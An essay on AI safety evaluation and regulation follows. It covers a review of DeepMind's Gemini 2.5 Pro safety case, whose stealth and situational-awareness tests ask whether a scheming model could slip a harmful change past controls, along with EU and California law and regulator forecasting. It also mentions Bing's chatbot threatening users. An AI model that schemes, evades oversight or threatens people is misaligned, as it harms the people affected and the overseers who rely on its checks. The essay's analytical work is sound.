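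The reviewers first looked for severe harm that had required no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, faulty software cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. DeepMind hadn't defined severe harm, so the reviewers set their own threshold, which included losses above $1 billion. Of the two cases, only the CrowdStrike update caused losses that large. Both cases show that one bad change can get past ordinary controls, which undermines DeepMind's assumption that only a very stealthy model could do severe harm. But both were accidents, so they don't show how a scheming model would get a harmful change accepted.

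The tests were also less varied than their number suggested. Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness checked whether the model would notice that it had to edit a configuration file to finish its task. A model could fail these tests either because it was unaware of its situation or because it was bad at using the tools. Barrett and colleagues therefore treat the failures as moderate evidence that the model doesn't reliably notice and make the edit in such tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacks the awareness that would matter in real use. They reached a similar conclusion on stealth, where only two of the five tests gave the claim much support.

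Their broadest objection was that product tests alone can't justify releasing a system that could cause severe harm. Safety engineers often require the chance of a catastrophic failure to be about one in a billion. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take 3 billion trials without a failure. Industries such as aviation therefore also ask for evidence about how a company designs its products and handles warnings. An AI developer could supply records of its training decisions, or show that a safety team has stopped a deployment. Unlike a capability test, this evidence can help show whether findings lead to decisions and remedies.

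Evidence about a company's processes isn't sufficient either. Boeing developed the 737 MAX in an industry that demands a great deal of it.

The review doesn't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. The reviewers held the safety case to the standard for a release decision, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or had meant it only as research. They also praised DeepMind for publishing it, and said its gaps reflected the state of the whole field. The review took about four person-months.

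### What the law asks developers to show

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, to assess and reduce large-scale risks, and to report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. It asks companies to model these risks with "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues point out that the code doesn't define the term and that experts don't agree on which methods qualify. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that the code accepts qualitative estimates as well as numerical ones. A developer could therefore rate a disaster "unlikely", a claim that is almost impossible to prove wrong afterwards.

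California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must summarise the results of those assessments and describe the role of outside evaluators. The state can fine a company that breaks its own framework. Jackson and colleagues find that SB 53, too, largely leaves the method of assessment open.

Both laws deal with outcomes mainly through incident reports, which can show that harm happened but not how much harm testing prevented. The European code also calls for companies to keep monitoring their models after release. Neither law requires a developer to show that its tests predicted or reduced harm, so a company could comply fully even if its tests prevented no harm.

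### What a regulator could add

A regulator could require developers to state numerical forecasts before each release. OpenAI's deployment simulations show that a developer can make such forecasts for misbehaviour in ordinary chat. Forecasts could also cover later links in the chain, such as how many novices would complete a harmless stand-in task with the model's help, or how many blocked users would return under another name within a month. Murray and colleagues plan to register predictions about uplift studies before the results are known, because these studies may provide the clearest check on their models.

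The regulator would then compare the forecasts with what happened. If developers give ranges that they are 90 percent sure of, about 18 of every 20 should contain the true figure. A company that gets only 11 right is overconfident, and the regulator could ask it for wider safety margins next time. Developers might respond by always forecasting the worst. Tying the release decision to the forecast would discourage this, because an overly pessimistic forecast would delay their own product.

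Checks on actual harm are harder to interpret because many other things change at the same time. Still, if a risk model predicts that AI will increase damage tenfold and consistently kept records show no rise, the modellers should look for the error in the model.

Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe preferred to update risk models after important changes, such as the release of a much more capable model or the discovery of a new kind of attack, rather than only on fixed dates. They also thought that no organisation should both help a developer and audit it.

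A duty to answer findings in writing, like the one American law places on the Secretary of Transportation, would directly affect the chance that findings lead to action. If it raised that chance from 0.5 to 0.8 in the invented example, testing would avert about 13 harms instead of 8. Forecasts and later checks might not avert any harms by themselves, but they would show whether either estimate was roughly correct.

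Companies may be reluctant to put a dangerous weakness in writing before they have fixed it. The workshop participants suggested legally protecting those who report in good faith, and giving trusted technical bodies more detail than the public gets. They cited a confidential system for reporting aviation safety problems, which NASA runs because companies hesitated to share such information with their regulator.

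### Who has to prove what

People who argue about the burden of proof often mean different burdens. A developer may have to prove that a model is safe before releasing it, or a government may have to prove that a rule will reduce harm before imposing it.

Barnett and Thiergart worry about false confidence and want more proof from developers. They would keep running evaluations even where nobody can justify the assumptions behind them, because the results are still informative, but they would not let a developer use those results to argue that its model is safe. Their concern is reasonable, because false confidence can lead a company to drop other precautions.

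Others want governments to have more proof before they regulate. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53, and said that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". The same year, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors wrote that lawmakers should require a high standard of evidence for a risk before adopting "highly committal" policies. Rules based on mistaken fears can delay useful products and commit regulators to a test that measures the wrong thing.

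Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that too high a standard of evidence can prevent people from ever getting that evidence. Companies hold much of the relevant information and choose what to release. For example, Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot had threatened users in 2023. A government that waits for proof will also tend to neglect the harms that are much harder to measure. Casper and colleagues compare today's calls for more evidence with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' use of scientific doubt to delay regulation. The comparison is a good reason to ask who benefits from waiting, but it doesn't show that any particular AI rule would work.

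They also recall that the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it was destroyed during launch in 1986, and that this record helped lead people to neglect safety warnings. The example supports both concerns, because the earlier successes created false confidence and anyone who had demanded proof of harm before acting would have received it too late.

The two sides disagree less about cheap rules than about expensive ones. Casper and colleagues want governments to start with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to document and report. Bommasani and his co-authors reserve their high standard of evidence for policies that are hard to reverse. Publishing the number of failures and trials in each test costs a developer almost nothing, so a government needs little evidence to require it. Banning a model until its developer proves it safe could cost billions,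 so a ban needs a much stronger case unless the possible harm is just as large.

The invented calculation shows how much a regulator would need to know to decide whether to require testing. Suppose each harm costs $1 million and compulsory testing costs $2 million a year. A rule requiring testing then covers its cost if it averts at least two harms a year. At the central estimate it averts 8.4. It still averts slightly more than two if either the chance that the developer acts or the chance that the person has no substitute is at the bottom of its range, but only about 0.6 if both are. The regulator could adopt the rule now, require developers to collect evidence on those two factors, and set a date for dropping the rule if both turn out to be low.
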